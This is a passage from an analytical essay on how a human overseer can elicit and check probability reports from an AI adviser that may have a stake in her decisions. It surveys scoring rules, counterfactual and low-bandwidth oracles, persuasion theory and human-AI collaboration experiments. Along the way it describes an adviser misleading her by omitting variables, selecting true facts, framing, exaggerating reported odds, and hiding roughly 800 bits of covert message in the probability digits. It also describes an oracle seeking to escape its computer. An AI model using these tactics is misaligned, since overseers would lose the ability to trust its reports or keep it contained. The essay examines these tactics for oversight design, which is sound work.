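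If a machine scores the adviser on the whole state, the adviser loses 0.056 nats by leaving out this arrow. An adviser with unlimited arrows would therefore include it, but one with a limit will pick the arrows that add most to its score. Suppose it rains at the waterworks half the time, and always at both gates or neither. An arrow from "rain at the north gate" to "rain at the south gate" then adds 0.69 nats, twelve times as much as the arrow between the pumps. An adviser that gains γ if the overseer overlooks the joint failure will drop the pump arrow unless β is at least about 18γ. The overseer could draw the arrows herself, but then she has to know about the shared power supply.

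### Scoring a distribution that nobody reads

The length of the report is a problem for a reader but not for a scoring machine. The log score uses only the probability given to the true state, so the other billion states don't enter into it. (The Brier score also needs the sum of all the squared probabilities.)

The adviser can therefore hand over a program instead of a list. After the winter, engineers record the actual values of the 30 variables. A machine runs the program to get the probability of the first value, then of the second given the first, and so on. Multiplying the 30 probabilities gives the probability of the whole state. If each is 0.9, the product is about 0.04 and the log score is −3.2.

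The machine queries the program about one yes-or-no variable at a time. Whatever probability the program doesn't give to "yes" goes to "no", so the probabilities of all the states add up to 1. If the machine instead queried it for the probability of the actual state, the program could return 1 every time. The overseer also has to freeze the program before the winter, so that nobody can adjust it to fit what happened.

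Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, go further and reward an AI only for answers that nobody reads. An oracle, in their sense, is an AI that can act only by answering questions. Their "counterfactual oracle" works as follows:

1. The oracle gives its answer, and a random draw determines whether anyone will read it.
2. Usually the oracle shuts down with a reward of 0, and people then read the answer.
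3. Occasionally the answer stays hidden. An automatic system waits for the outcome and pays the oracle by a proper scoring rule.

The oracle can earn a reward only when its answer is hidden, so it gains nothing by trying to influence readers. In the bank example, it would report how likely a run is when customers see no forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke set no limit on the answer's length, and a single reward can add up the scores for many questions, so the method could cover a full posterior.

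The drawback is that the forecast predicts what would happen if nobody read it. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment, a small neural network forecast the profits of 26 invented companies, and its error on hidden forecasts fell to zero. When investors and customers saw the forecast, a company's profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of the forecast. A forecast of 6, which would have been right if hidden, led to a profit of 7.8. Further training on hidden forecasts could not correct this error.

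The hidden cases also need real outcomes. A doctor who asks whether a treatment will work gets a useful answer only if someone tests the treatment when the answer stays hidden. Nobody may ask a second oracle the same question in the meantime, because the first would then allow for the effects of the second one's answer.

The oracle could instead report only the most likely value and its probability. A machine can score this much shorter answer. If the score curve rises with the probability, as p² does, the oracle does best by naming the value it thinks is most likely, just as Damani and colleagues' model did best by giving its most likely answer. For 30 yes-or-no variables, the report would be 30 values and one number. But suppose each of 30 components independently has a 95 percent chance of being sound. The most likely state is that all of them are sound, which has a probability of 21 percent.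 The oracle would honestly name that state, although there is a 79 percent chance that at least one component is broken.

### Answering questions on demand

An overseer who can't read the whole distribution can ask for the parts she needs, such as the probability of "fixed, no leak" for the software patch. Bengio and colleagues designed the Predictor in Scientist AI to answer queries this way, one at a time, over a vast set of statements.

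Answers given one at a time may be inconsistent. An adviser might give a probability of 0.9 that a patch works, 0.4 that there is a leak if it works, and 0.8 that it works without a leak, although the first two figures imply 0.54 for the third. This needn't be deliberate, as Bengio and colleagues expect a neural network's immediate answers to be fast but sometimes incoherent. Their Predictor can instead average its answer over several possible explanations and show them to the overseer, who can then ask about them.

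Follow-up queries can expose a contradiction before anyone knows the outcome. The overseer asks for the probability of "fixed, no leak", then for the two probabilities whose product should equal it, and compares. This works even for patches that she never installs. To claim 0.80 without contradicting itself, the adviser has to misstate the other answers too. When she scores all three answers with the log score, the smallest penalty for a consistent lie is 0.342 nats, twice the penalty for lying on the single question. But a consistent set of lies passes every comparison, so she still needs the score.

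Random queries are useful for answers that the adviser expects nobody to check. Suppose it commits to answers to 1,000 questions, and the overseer then picks one at random and scores it. Honesty is still best on every question, because she might pick any of them. But the expected penalty for lying on one question is only a thousandth of what it would be if she were certain to score it, and an adviser with a stake in one decision may well accept that. The overseer should therefore always score the answers she acts on, and use random picks for the rest.

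She can avoid contradictions altogether by taking her answers from the frozen program. Ordinary code can draw 10,000 random states from the program, one variable at a time, and count how many are "fixed, no leak". That fraction will usually be within 0.01 of the program's probability, however many variables there are. All answers based on the same 10,000 states will be consistent with each other. This doesn't work for very rare events, since a one-in-a-million disaster probably won't appear in the sample.

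It is still hard to know what to ask. Thirty variables form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, so random questions will rarely find the combination that matters. Well-chosen follow-up questions narrow the search much faster. Zheng and Meister point out that a player who routinely wins at Twenty Questions can pick out one item from about a million.

For example, the overseer could ask for the chance that both pumps last the winter, then ask which other variable would change that figure most if she knew its value. Code could compute the answer from the frozen program, and it would be the shared power supply, provided that the supply is among the 30 variables. If she instead lets the adviser choose which variable to mention, it regains some of the control it lost when she asked her own questions.

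### One number for each action

The shortest report that still lets the overseer decide gives the expected utility of each action. Her approval threshold of 0.8 is consistent with gaining 1 from a good patch and losing 4 from a bad one. With a 0.54 chance that the patch is good, approving it has an expected utility of 0.54 − 4 × 0.46, or −1.30. Refusing has a utility of 0, so she refuses. The 30 variables no longer affect the report's length.

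To calculate that number, the adviser needs to know the overseer's values. Suppose it assumes a leak would lower her utility by only 0.3 instead of 4. Its expected utility for approval is then 0.54 − 0.36 × 0.3 − 0.10 × 4, or about 0.03, and it recommends the patch. She can't tell from the single number whether the adviser thinks a leak is unlikely or thinks it doesn't matter. If she supplies the values herself, she has to say in advance how bad every relevant outcome would be, including outcomes she hasn't thought of.

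Each expected utility is also a forecast of what would happen if she took that action, so she can't check the figures for the actions she rejects unless she sometimes chooses at random. The report is short only if the list of actions is short. Thirty separate repairs, each of which she can order or not, make over a billion possible plans.

### Persuasion with few messages

With all of these methods, the overseer reads far fewer messages than there are states. Economists have studied how a sender uses a limited number of messages when it is not scored for accuracy and only wants a particular action. Their results show how much a short report is worth without the scoring rule.

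In *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, Aybas and Turkel (2020) consider a receiver who has one suitable action for each state and a safe default. Suppose a waterworks has 800 pumps, of which 400 are sound, 200 have a worn bearing and 200 have a cracked shaft. The overseer can leave each pump running, replace its bearing or replace its shaft. The right choice gains her 1 and a wrong one loses her 4, so she makes one of these choices only if she is at least 80 percent sure it is right. Otherwise she orders an inspection, which gains her nothing. The adviser wants only to keep inspections to a minimum.

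With three messages, the adviser can tell her the true state of every pump, and she doesn't have to inspect any. With two, its best plan is to send one message for the 400 sound pumps, 50 of the worn pumps and 50 of the cracked ones. After this message she is exactly 80 percent sure that the pump is sound, so she leaves all 500 running. The adviser sends the other message for the remaining 150 worn and 150 cracked pumps, and she inspects all 300.

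| Report | Pumps not inspected | Overseer's total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Three messages, all true states | 800 | 800 |
| Two messages, best for the overseer ("sound" or "faulty") | 400 | 400 |
| Two messages, best for the adviser | 500 | 0 |

With one fewer message, the adviser's successes fall from 800 to 500 and the overseer loses her entire gain. Half of her loss comes from the limit itself, because even the most helpful report with two messages gains her only 400. The other half comes from the adviser's choice of which pumps to mix.

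Aybas and Turkel prove that a sender limited to k messages instead of k + 1 loses at most 2/(k + 1) of its payoff, measured from its worst outcome. The limit is two-thirds when the sender goes from three messages to two, and one-fifth when it goes from ten to nine. A sender with many messages therefore loses little if it has one fewer.

Rare states are the easiest to leave out. Suppose that, as in the earlier proportions, 600 of 1,000 pumps are sound, 300 are worn and 100 are cracked. With two messages, the adviser can mix 67 of the cracked pumps with the sound ones and 33 with the worn ones. Each message is then 90 percent reliable, so the overseer acts on both and never orders an inspection. The two-message limit doesn't hurt the adviser, but the overseer never replaces a cracked shaft. In Aybas and Turkel's model, this plan is optimal whenever the most likely states, one for each message,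 together have enough prior probability to reach the receiver's threshold.

Fewer messages can occasionally help the receiver. In another of their examples, she prefers two messages to three, because a sender with three can be vague about two of the states, while a sender with two has to make her more certain about one of them. She never gains from a limit on messages if the sender wants the same thing she does.

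An adviser can also make one message cover several decisions. Le Treust and Tomala (2017), in *Persuasion with limited communication capacity*, describe a firm that wants investors to approve as many projects as possible. Each project is equally likely to be good or bad. Investors gain 1 from approving a good project and lose 7 from approving a bad one, so they approve a project if they are at least 7/8 sure it is good. The firm can send only half as many yes-or-no messages as there are projects.

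| What the firm does | Projects approved out of 420 |
|---|---|
| Has a message for every project | 240 |
| Covers half the projects and ignores the rest | 120 |
| Uses one message for each pair | 140 |
| Ties a very large number together | up to about 218 |

For a pair, the firm sends "good" every time if both projects are good, one time in six if only one is, and never if both are bad. Each project in an endorsed pair has exactly a 7/8 chance of being good. Grouping more projects together lets the firm keep up to 91 percent of its approvals with half the messages.

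Le Treust and Tomala prove that this upper limit depends on the channel only through its capacity in bits. Persuasion takes fewer bits than reporting the full truth. With a message for every project, the firm's persuasive plan conveys 0.69 bits per project, while an honest list of the good projects conveys 1 bit. The prosecutor's investigation conveys 0.28 bits per defendant, while the full truth conveys 0.88. An overseer who keeps shortening the report will therefore lose the full truth well before she makes persuasion difficult. As the capacity approaches zero, the sender gains almost nothing from persuasion, and the overseer learns almost nothing.

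### Restricting the output for safety

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose short answers as a safety measure against a different danger. They assume an AI of unlimited intelligence that wants to escape its computer and can find words that would lead its users to release it. Their "low-bandwidth oracle" can choose only from a list of answers that people already consider safe. If a dangerous message must be at least a certain length, the list can include every shorter message. In the extreme case, the oracle can answer only yes or no.

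The oracle's reward must depend only on its current answer, because otherwise it could spread a dangerous message over several harmless ones. Suppose the overseer is confident that 5-bit messages are safe, but her question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes 10 bits. She could ask two oracles for 5 bits each, but this is safe only if she can check and reward the first half before she asks for the second. If she can't, the two oracles might coordinate on halves that are safe separately but dangerous together.

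People always read the low-bandwidth oracle's answers, so its answers can affect the outcomes that determine its reward. If it names the stock that will do best next week, investors may push up the price. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer stays the same once people know it. They also suggest that an overseer who asks which research project to fund should fund both the oracle's choice and a random project, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice does.

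A one-bit limit would not have stopped the prosecutor, who needs only the two results g and i. Both would be on any list of safe answers, because neither is dangerous in itself. If the AI cares about the verdict, a short list of answers doesn't keep it honest, but a proper score with a large enough accuracy weight does.

A full posterior has plenty of room for a hidden message. In the 240-number network, the adviser could choose the third decimal digit of every probability by moving each number by at most 0.005. If the overseer scores each number with the curve p², this lowers the adviser's expected score by at most 0.006 in total. The 240 digits can carry about 800 bits, which is 160 times the 5-bit limit. A person would probably not notice the message, but another program could read it and act on it. An adviser that cares only about its score has no reason to hide a message, but Armstrong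 and O'Rourke assume that the AI values escaping more than any other reward.

The two designs can partly be combined. A machine could score the full posterior without anyone reading it, while the overseer sees only answers rounded to the nearest 5 percentage points. Each answer then has 21 possible values and fits within 5 bits. But ten answers together can carry up to 44 bits, and Armstrong and O'Rourke's rule would require the overseer to settle the reward for each answer before asking the next question. If the rewards depend on whether a pump lasts the winter, she could ask only one question a year, and she would have to give up the follow-up questions that help her find what the adviser left out.

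## What a human overseer can do with a posterior

By Blackwell's theorem, a full report is at least as useful as any coarser or noisier version of it, whatever the overseer has to decide. The theorem assumes that she combines the report correctly with what else she knows and reads it without effort. People who received AI predictions in experiments fell well short of this standard, and in some cases they would have decided better without the prediction.

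### Weighing the AI's probability

In 2023 Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz gave radiologists an AI's probabilities for conditions that might show up on X-rays. The radiologists assessed the same cases with and without the AI. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) recounts that they knew the probabilities were well calibrated, but many overrode confident predictions with less accurate judgements of their own. According to the study's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), the radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own and ignored the correlation between the two.

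Suppose that, before any evidence, a pump is equally likely to be faulty or sound. The overseer's inspection alone supports a 0.3 probability of a fault, or odds of 3 to 7. The AI runs a separate test and reports 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given the pump's condition, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds to give 27 to 7, a probability of about 0.79. An overseer who gives the AI's report too little weight will arrive at a lower probability.

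Economists often model people's mistakes by raising each of the odds to a power before multiplying them. A power of 1 is correct, and a lower power means the person underweights that evidence. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) gives the powers for the radiologists and for members of the public who checked facts with an AI's help.

| Reader | Power for the AI's odds | Power for own odds | Belief that the pump is faulty |
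|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 1 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Radiologists | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| Fact-checkers | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.60 |

Suppose an overseer replaces a pump when a fault is more likely than not. If she reasoned like the radiologists, she would leave this one running. The fact-checkers' estimates would also be too low, but mainly because they trust their own evidence too much. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice.

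Doctors can also trust an AI too much. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, each with a category suggested by an AI. In 12 cases the suggestion was deliberately wrong. When it was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. The radiologists saw a category, not a probability, which may explain part of the contrast with the 2023 study. In real clinical use, *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) finds that radiologists accept an AI's negative results more readily than its positive ones.

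*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) measured how people's beliefs change after a short AI message. In each of 160 rounds, 377 Americans estimated the probability that a person in a photograph was over 21. They then saw "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21" and could revise their estimate. A proper scoring rule determined their bonus.

If such a message is right 80 percent of the time, then under Bayes' rule "over" should move a belief of 0.5 to 0.80 but a belief of 0.05 only to 0.17. The participants instead moved furthest when the AI contradicted a belief they held strongly, and hardly moved when it confirmed what they already thought. On average, "over" had no effect on people who already gave that possibility more than about 62 percent. An overseer who starts at 0.7 and needs 0.8 to act might therefore ignore good evidence for acting.

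About half the participants also learned how accurate the AI was and how often it gave each message in each case, but they showed the same pattern. These participants knew the AI's signal and still didn't update as Bayes' rule requires, whereas in the theory of persuasion, a receiver who knows the sender's signal draws the right conclusion from it.

### Evidence that both have seen

Suppose an engineer's note raises the probability that a pump is faulty from 0.5 to 0.8. The overseer has read the note, and the AI also reports 0.8. If the AI's figure comes from a separate test, she should multiply the two odds of 4 to 1 to get 16 to 1, a probability of about 0.94. But if the AI has only read the same note, she should stay at 0.8, because multiplying would count the note twice.

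Amin, Bennouna and colleagues call this correlation neglect in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026). They model how its effects depend on how much the person's knowledge overlaps with the AI's, and when it makes the AI's help harmful.

The radiologists' weights would give 0.83 in both cases. That is nearly right if the AI read the same note and much too low if it ran its own test. No fixed weights can be right in both cases, and an overseer can't tell from the AI's probability of a fault which case applies. So she can safely use the AI's posterior in place of its evidence only if she has no evidence of her own, or if hers is independent of the AI's once the state is known. Otherwise she needs to know where the AI's figure came from. She could also give the AI her own evidence and ask for a new probability, which leaves the weighing to the AI.

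### How much of a prediction to show

If people misuse probabilities, a vaguer message might serve them better. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with 1,501 American adults, who each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. For every statement, they saw a calibrated probability from OpenAI's language model GPT-4o and could also search the web. A proper scoring rule determined their pay.

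Agarwal and colleagues plotted the participants' accuracy against the AI's probability. If this curve is convex, merging several probabilities into one vaguer message can't raise average accuracy, for the same reason that garbling can't raise a proper score. The curve was close to convex, so people who have to decide for themselves do best with the exact probability.

Participants still wasted much of the information in the AI's probability. When it was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have been right more often if they had followed it. When it was 0.5, they were right 62 percent of the time, so their own research added something. A second experiment compared five designs, using new participants and 40 statements for each participant.

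| Who decides | What people see | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| People | No prediction | 68.9% |
| People | Exact probability | 72.3% |
| People | One of three probabilities | 72.5% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | No prediction | 74.7% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | Exact probability | 74.9% |

The AI alone would have been right about 73.3 percent of the time, more often than people who saw its exact probabilities. For a single yes-or-no question, showing these people one of three messages, roughly "likely false", "uncertain" or "likely true", worked as well as showing them the exact probability.

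Participants' overconfidence explains most of the lost accuracy. In the first experiment, 29 percent of the statements they called certainly false were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the underweighting of the AI would raise it by only 0.1. Participants also spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of 0.5. This did little harm here, but Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Dell'Acqua in which a more precise AI signal reduced effort so much that overall accuracy fell.

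The best design lets the AI decide whenever it is confident. If the AI has a stake in the decision, this design works as an approval gate and gives the AI a reason to inflate its reports. Agarwal and colleagues, whose AI had no stake, recalibrate its predictions against known outcomes. With an AI that had a stake, recalibration would correct only the average inflation. Agarwal and colleagues also estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, the best mix of AI and human decisions would be negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. On tasks where humans add so little accuracy, the main reason to keep a human overseer would be that the AI might not be neutral.

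### When reading takes effort

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* attributes people's failure to use calibrated probabilities to the mental effort of using them. Economists model this with rational inattention, in which a reader chooses how much to absorb by weighing the benefit of better decisions against the effort.

In *Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) consider an adviser that wants the reader to decide well but gives no weight to her effort. They show that the adviser should disclose everything if the reader is uncertain about a single yes-or-no question. When there are more than two possibilities, withholding some information can improve her decision by redirecting her attention.

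In a hypothetical example, the overseer receives a page about bearings and a page about shafts, and she values each minute of her time at 1.

| She reads | Minutes | Damage prevented | Net benefit to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearings only | 5 | 30 | 25 |
| Shafts only | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Both | 25 | 48 | 23 |

Reading both pages prevents less than 70 because some repairs fix both problems. She reads only the page about bearings. If the adviser removes it, she reads the page about shafts, and the damage prevented rises from 30 to 40.

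The waterworks' customers gain, but the overseer is worse off by 5. An overseer who chooses well what to read never benefits from having less to read, because she could have skipped the bearings page herself. Withholding the page helps only if her effort matters less than the decision, or if she chooses badly what to read.

An adviser that gains from shaft repairs would remove the same page, and the overseer could not tell its report from the helpful one. Bloedel and Segal study how a sender persuades a rationally inattentive receiver, where the sender has to consider both how much of a message the receiver will absorb and what it would lead her to believe.

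### Highlighting a few facts

An adviser can also point to the most important facts instead of giving numbers. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* compares a sophisticated reader, who asks why the algorithm chose these facts, with a naive one, who takes them at face value and can make a worse decision after seeing a true fact than without it.

Suppose three possibilities are equally likely: pump A is broken, pump B is broken, or neither is. In fact, both pumps work. A reader who hears nothing gives each pump a 1/3 chance of being broken, and her total squared error is 2/9. If she hears only that pump A works, she raises her estimate for pump B to 1/2, and her error rises to 1/4. Hearing about both pumps would remove the error, but an adviser that can mention only one leaves her with less error by saying nothing.

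The paper also simulates a naive reader who estimates the price and other features of 1,521 homes around Minneapolis. With no information about the home, she would have an error of 1.

| Features shown | Error |
|---|---|
| The same 10 for every home | 0.385 |
| 10 chosen for each home | 0.160 |
| All 43 | 0.236 |
| As many as help, chosen for each home (median 25) | 0.132 |

The reader's estimates are more accurate with ten well-chosen facts than with all 43, because the algorithm that chooses them has access to each home's actual market value. It can't show her the value, but it picks the features that bring her estimates closest to it. If a home is worth more than its features suggest, the algorithm can show her the attractive ones. The selection therefore contains information that the full list lacks, which is why the result only seems to contradict Blackwell's theorem.

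The same method works for any target. Suppose a home has ten attractive features, each of which raises the reader's estimate by $5,000, and ten unattractive ones, each of which lowers it by $5,000. If her estimate starts at $319,000 and she sees all 20, it stays there. An adviser that chooses which ten to show her can move it to $269,000, $369,000 or many values in between, and every feature it shows is real. The paper assumes that the algorithm and the reader have the same goal, and notes that a misaligned algorithm could deceive by leaving out the most relevant features.

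Scepticism about the selection isn't a reliable defence. In the paper's simulated data, a sophisticated reader did better than a naive one, but with three features chosen for each actual home, her error was slightly higher, at 0.264 compared with the naive reader's 0.249. Her inferences from the selection relied on a statistical model that didn't quite fit real homes.

### The same evidence in different words

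Wording can change what a reader concludes even if the evidence stays the same. Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Information Design with Large Language Models*, model this as a change in the reader's prior. The sender first chooses a framing, such as an advertising slogan, that doesn't depend on the facts of the case. The reader then updates by Bayes' rule from the prior that the framing suggested.

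In the courtroom, 30 percent of defendants are guilty. Suppose the prosecutor opens with a speech about rising crime, which raises the judge's prior to 40 percent. After the result g from his persuasive investigation, her posterior is 0.61 instead of 0.5. If she convicts at 0.6, she will convict these defendants, whom she would have acquitted without the speech, even though the investigation and its error rates are unchanged.

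He can do even better by redesigning the investigation to suit the speech. If the judge convicts whenever her probability of guilt is at least 0.5, the investigation can now return g for two-thirds of innocent defendants instead of three-sevenths. She then convicts 767 of every 1,000 defendants, only 300 of whom are guilty. The 60 percent limit on convictions no longer applies, because her beliefs average to the prior he suggested instead of the true one.

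A fully informative investigation would protect the overseer from framing, because it would leave her certain whatever her prior. Adopting an honest adviser's posterior unchanged would also protect her. But people who treat an AI's probability as one more piece of evidence, as the radiologists did, can still be swayed by framing.

Dütting and colleagues cite experiments in which people played the same game differently depending on its name, such as "Community Game" or "Stock Market Game". Wording also changes judged probabilities, as in partition dependence. Dütting and colleagues' own advertising experiment is weaker evidence about people because it uses language models to estimate how readers would respond to each slogan.

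### Scoring what the reader believes

A full posterior is usually too long to read, and people are bad at using even a single probability. Someone therefore has to choose a few facts or figures and put them into words. If the AI does this, it can again select what the overseer sees, which the full report was meant to prevent. A proper score on the full posterior doesn't prevent this, because the score doesn't depend on the summary.

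The most direct reply is to score the overseer's probability instead of the AI's report. The AI writes whatever it likes, the overseer reads it and states her probability, and a proper scoring rule scores the AI on that probability and the outcome. For the software patch, the AI's probability for "fixed, no leak" was 0.54, but its report omitted leaks and left the overseer at 0.855. Under the log score, that omission lowers the AI's expected score by 0.28 nats. The loss is the same whether selection, concepts or wording misled her. The AI also gains nothing by reporting trivia, such as whether the line count is even, because that doesn't improve her answer.

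Band and colleagues tried this in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024). They call a model linguistically calibrated if its text lets readers make calibrated forecasts. They first taught Llama 2 7B, a small open model, to include statements of confidence in longer texts, then used reinforcement learning to reward texts that helped a reader give calibrated answers to related questions. In both automated and human evaluations, the resulting model's texts led to better-calibrated answers than texts from models trained for factual accuracy, with similar accuracy. The improvement carried over to scientific and biomedical questions.

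LACIE has a simpler target. A listener model judges how confident a speaker sounds and accepts or rejects each answer, and training favours text that leads the listener to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. In a test with people, readers accepted 47 percent fewer wrong answers from the trained speaker and about as many right ones.

Agarwal and colleagues also used their data on people to work out the best message for two other goals. The AI should again disclose its exact probability if the goal is to bring the reader's probability close to the truth, but a message with only two possible values is best for getting people to follow the AI. A developer who rewards an AI when users accept its advice is therefore rewarding it for giving them less information.

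#### Paying for exaggeration

Scoring the reader's belief also removes the AI's reason to report its own belief. Suppose the AI believes a fault has probability 0.9, and the overseer, who has no evidence of her own and starts at 0.5, raises the AI's reported odds to the power 0.26, as the radiologists did. If the AI reports 0.9, she moves only to 0.64. The AI has to report 0.9998 to bring her to 0.9, so that report now gets the highest expected score.

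She ends up with the right belief, but the number she read is false. If she passes it to a colleague who uses a power of 0.8, the colleague will be 99.9 percent sure of a fault. Agarwal and colleagues also consider exaggerating the AI's prediction to offset people's underweighting of it, but warn that the benefit may fade once people learn the numbers aren't calibrated. To avoid exaggerated numbers, the overseer could require the AI to include its probability for the question in the text, score that number separately, and use the reader's score only to train how the AI chooses facts and explanations.

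#### When a model stands in for the reader

Training requires far more readings than people can provide, so Band and colleagues used language models as simulated readers. The AI then gets the highest reward by informing the simulated reader, whether or not the same text would inform a person.

For example, suppose a software library often leaks data, and the simulated reader takes this into account but the overseer has never heard of the library. If the AI names the library without mentioning leaks, the simulated reader's probability of "fixed, no leak" falls to 0.54, while the overseer's stays at 0.855. The AI gets the full score even though its text misleads her.

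Training could even produce a code, in which the AI's choice of what to show carries extra information. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* describes such rules. For example, an adviser that can show the condition of only one of two pumps might show pump A's if both are in the same condition and pump B's if they differ. A reader who knows the rule learns the condition of both pumps, while anyone else learns only the one shown. A simulated reader trained alongside the AI could pick up such a rule without anyone intending it.

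As with the text scores that Xu and colleagues studied, small errors in the simulation do limited harm. But training optimizes the simulated score, so it tends to find texts that the simulation scores too highly. Errors can also matter more than their size suggests. Dütting and colleagues prove that when the evidence is fixed, a tiny change in the reader's prior can make the sender's payoff jump, because the reader may be close to switching actions.

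An AI with a stake in approval still gains by moving the reader from 0.54 to the approval threshold of 0.80, unless β is at least about 5.9γ. It can now do this with true facts and well-chosen words instead of a false number, and training against simulated readers gives it practice in finding those facts and words. Dütting and colleagues also combine a model that predicts readers' beliefs with a search over wordings, which they use to find the most persuasive slogan.

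The overseer can limit these problems by testing some texts on real people. Suppose that after the AI has written its texts, she picks 1 in 100 at random and scores each of those only on what people believed after reading it. If she multiplies these scores by 100 and gives the other texts no score, the AI's average incentive is the same as if she had tested every text this way. As with randomised decisions, this works less well if training caps the reward.
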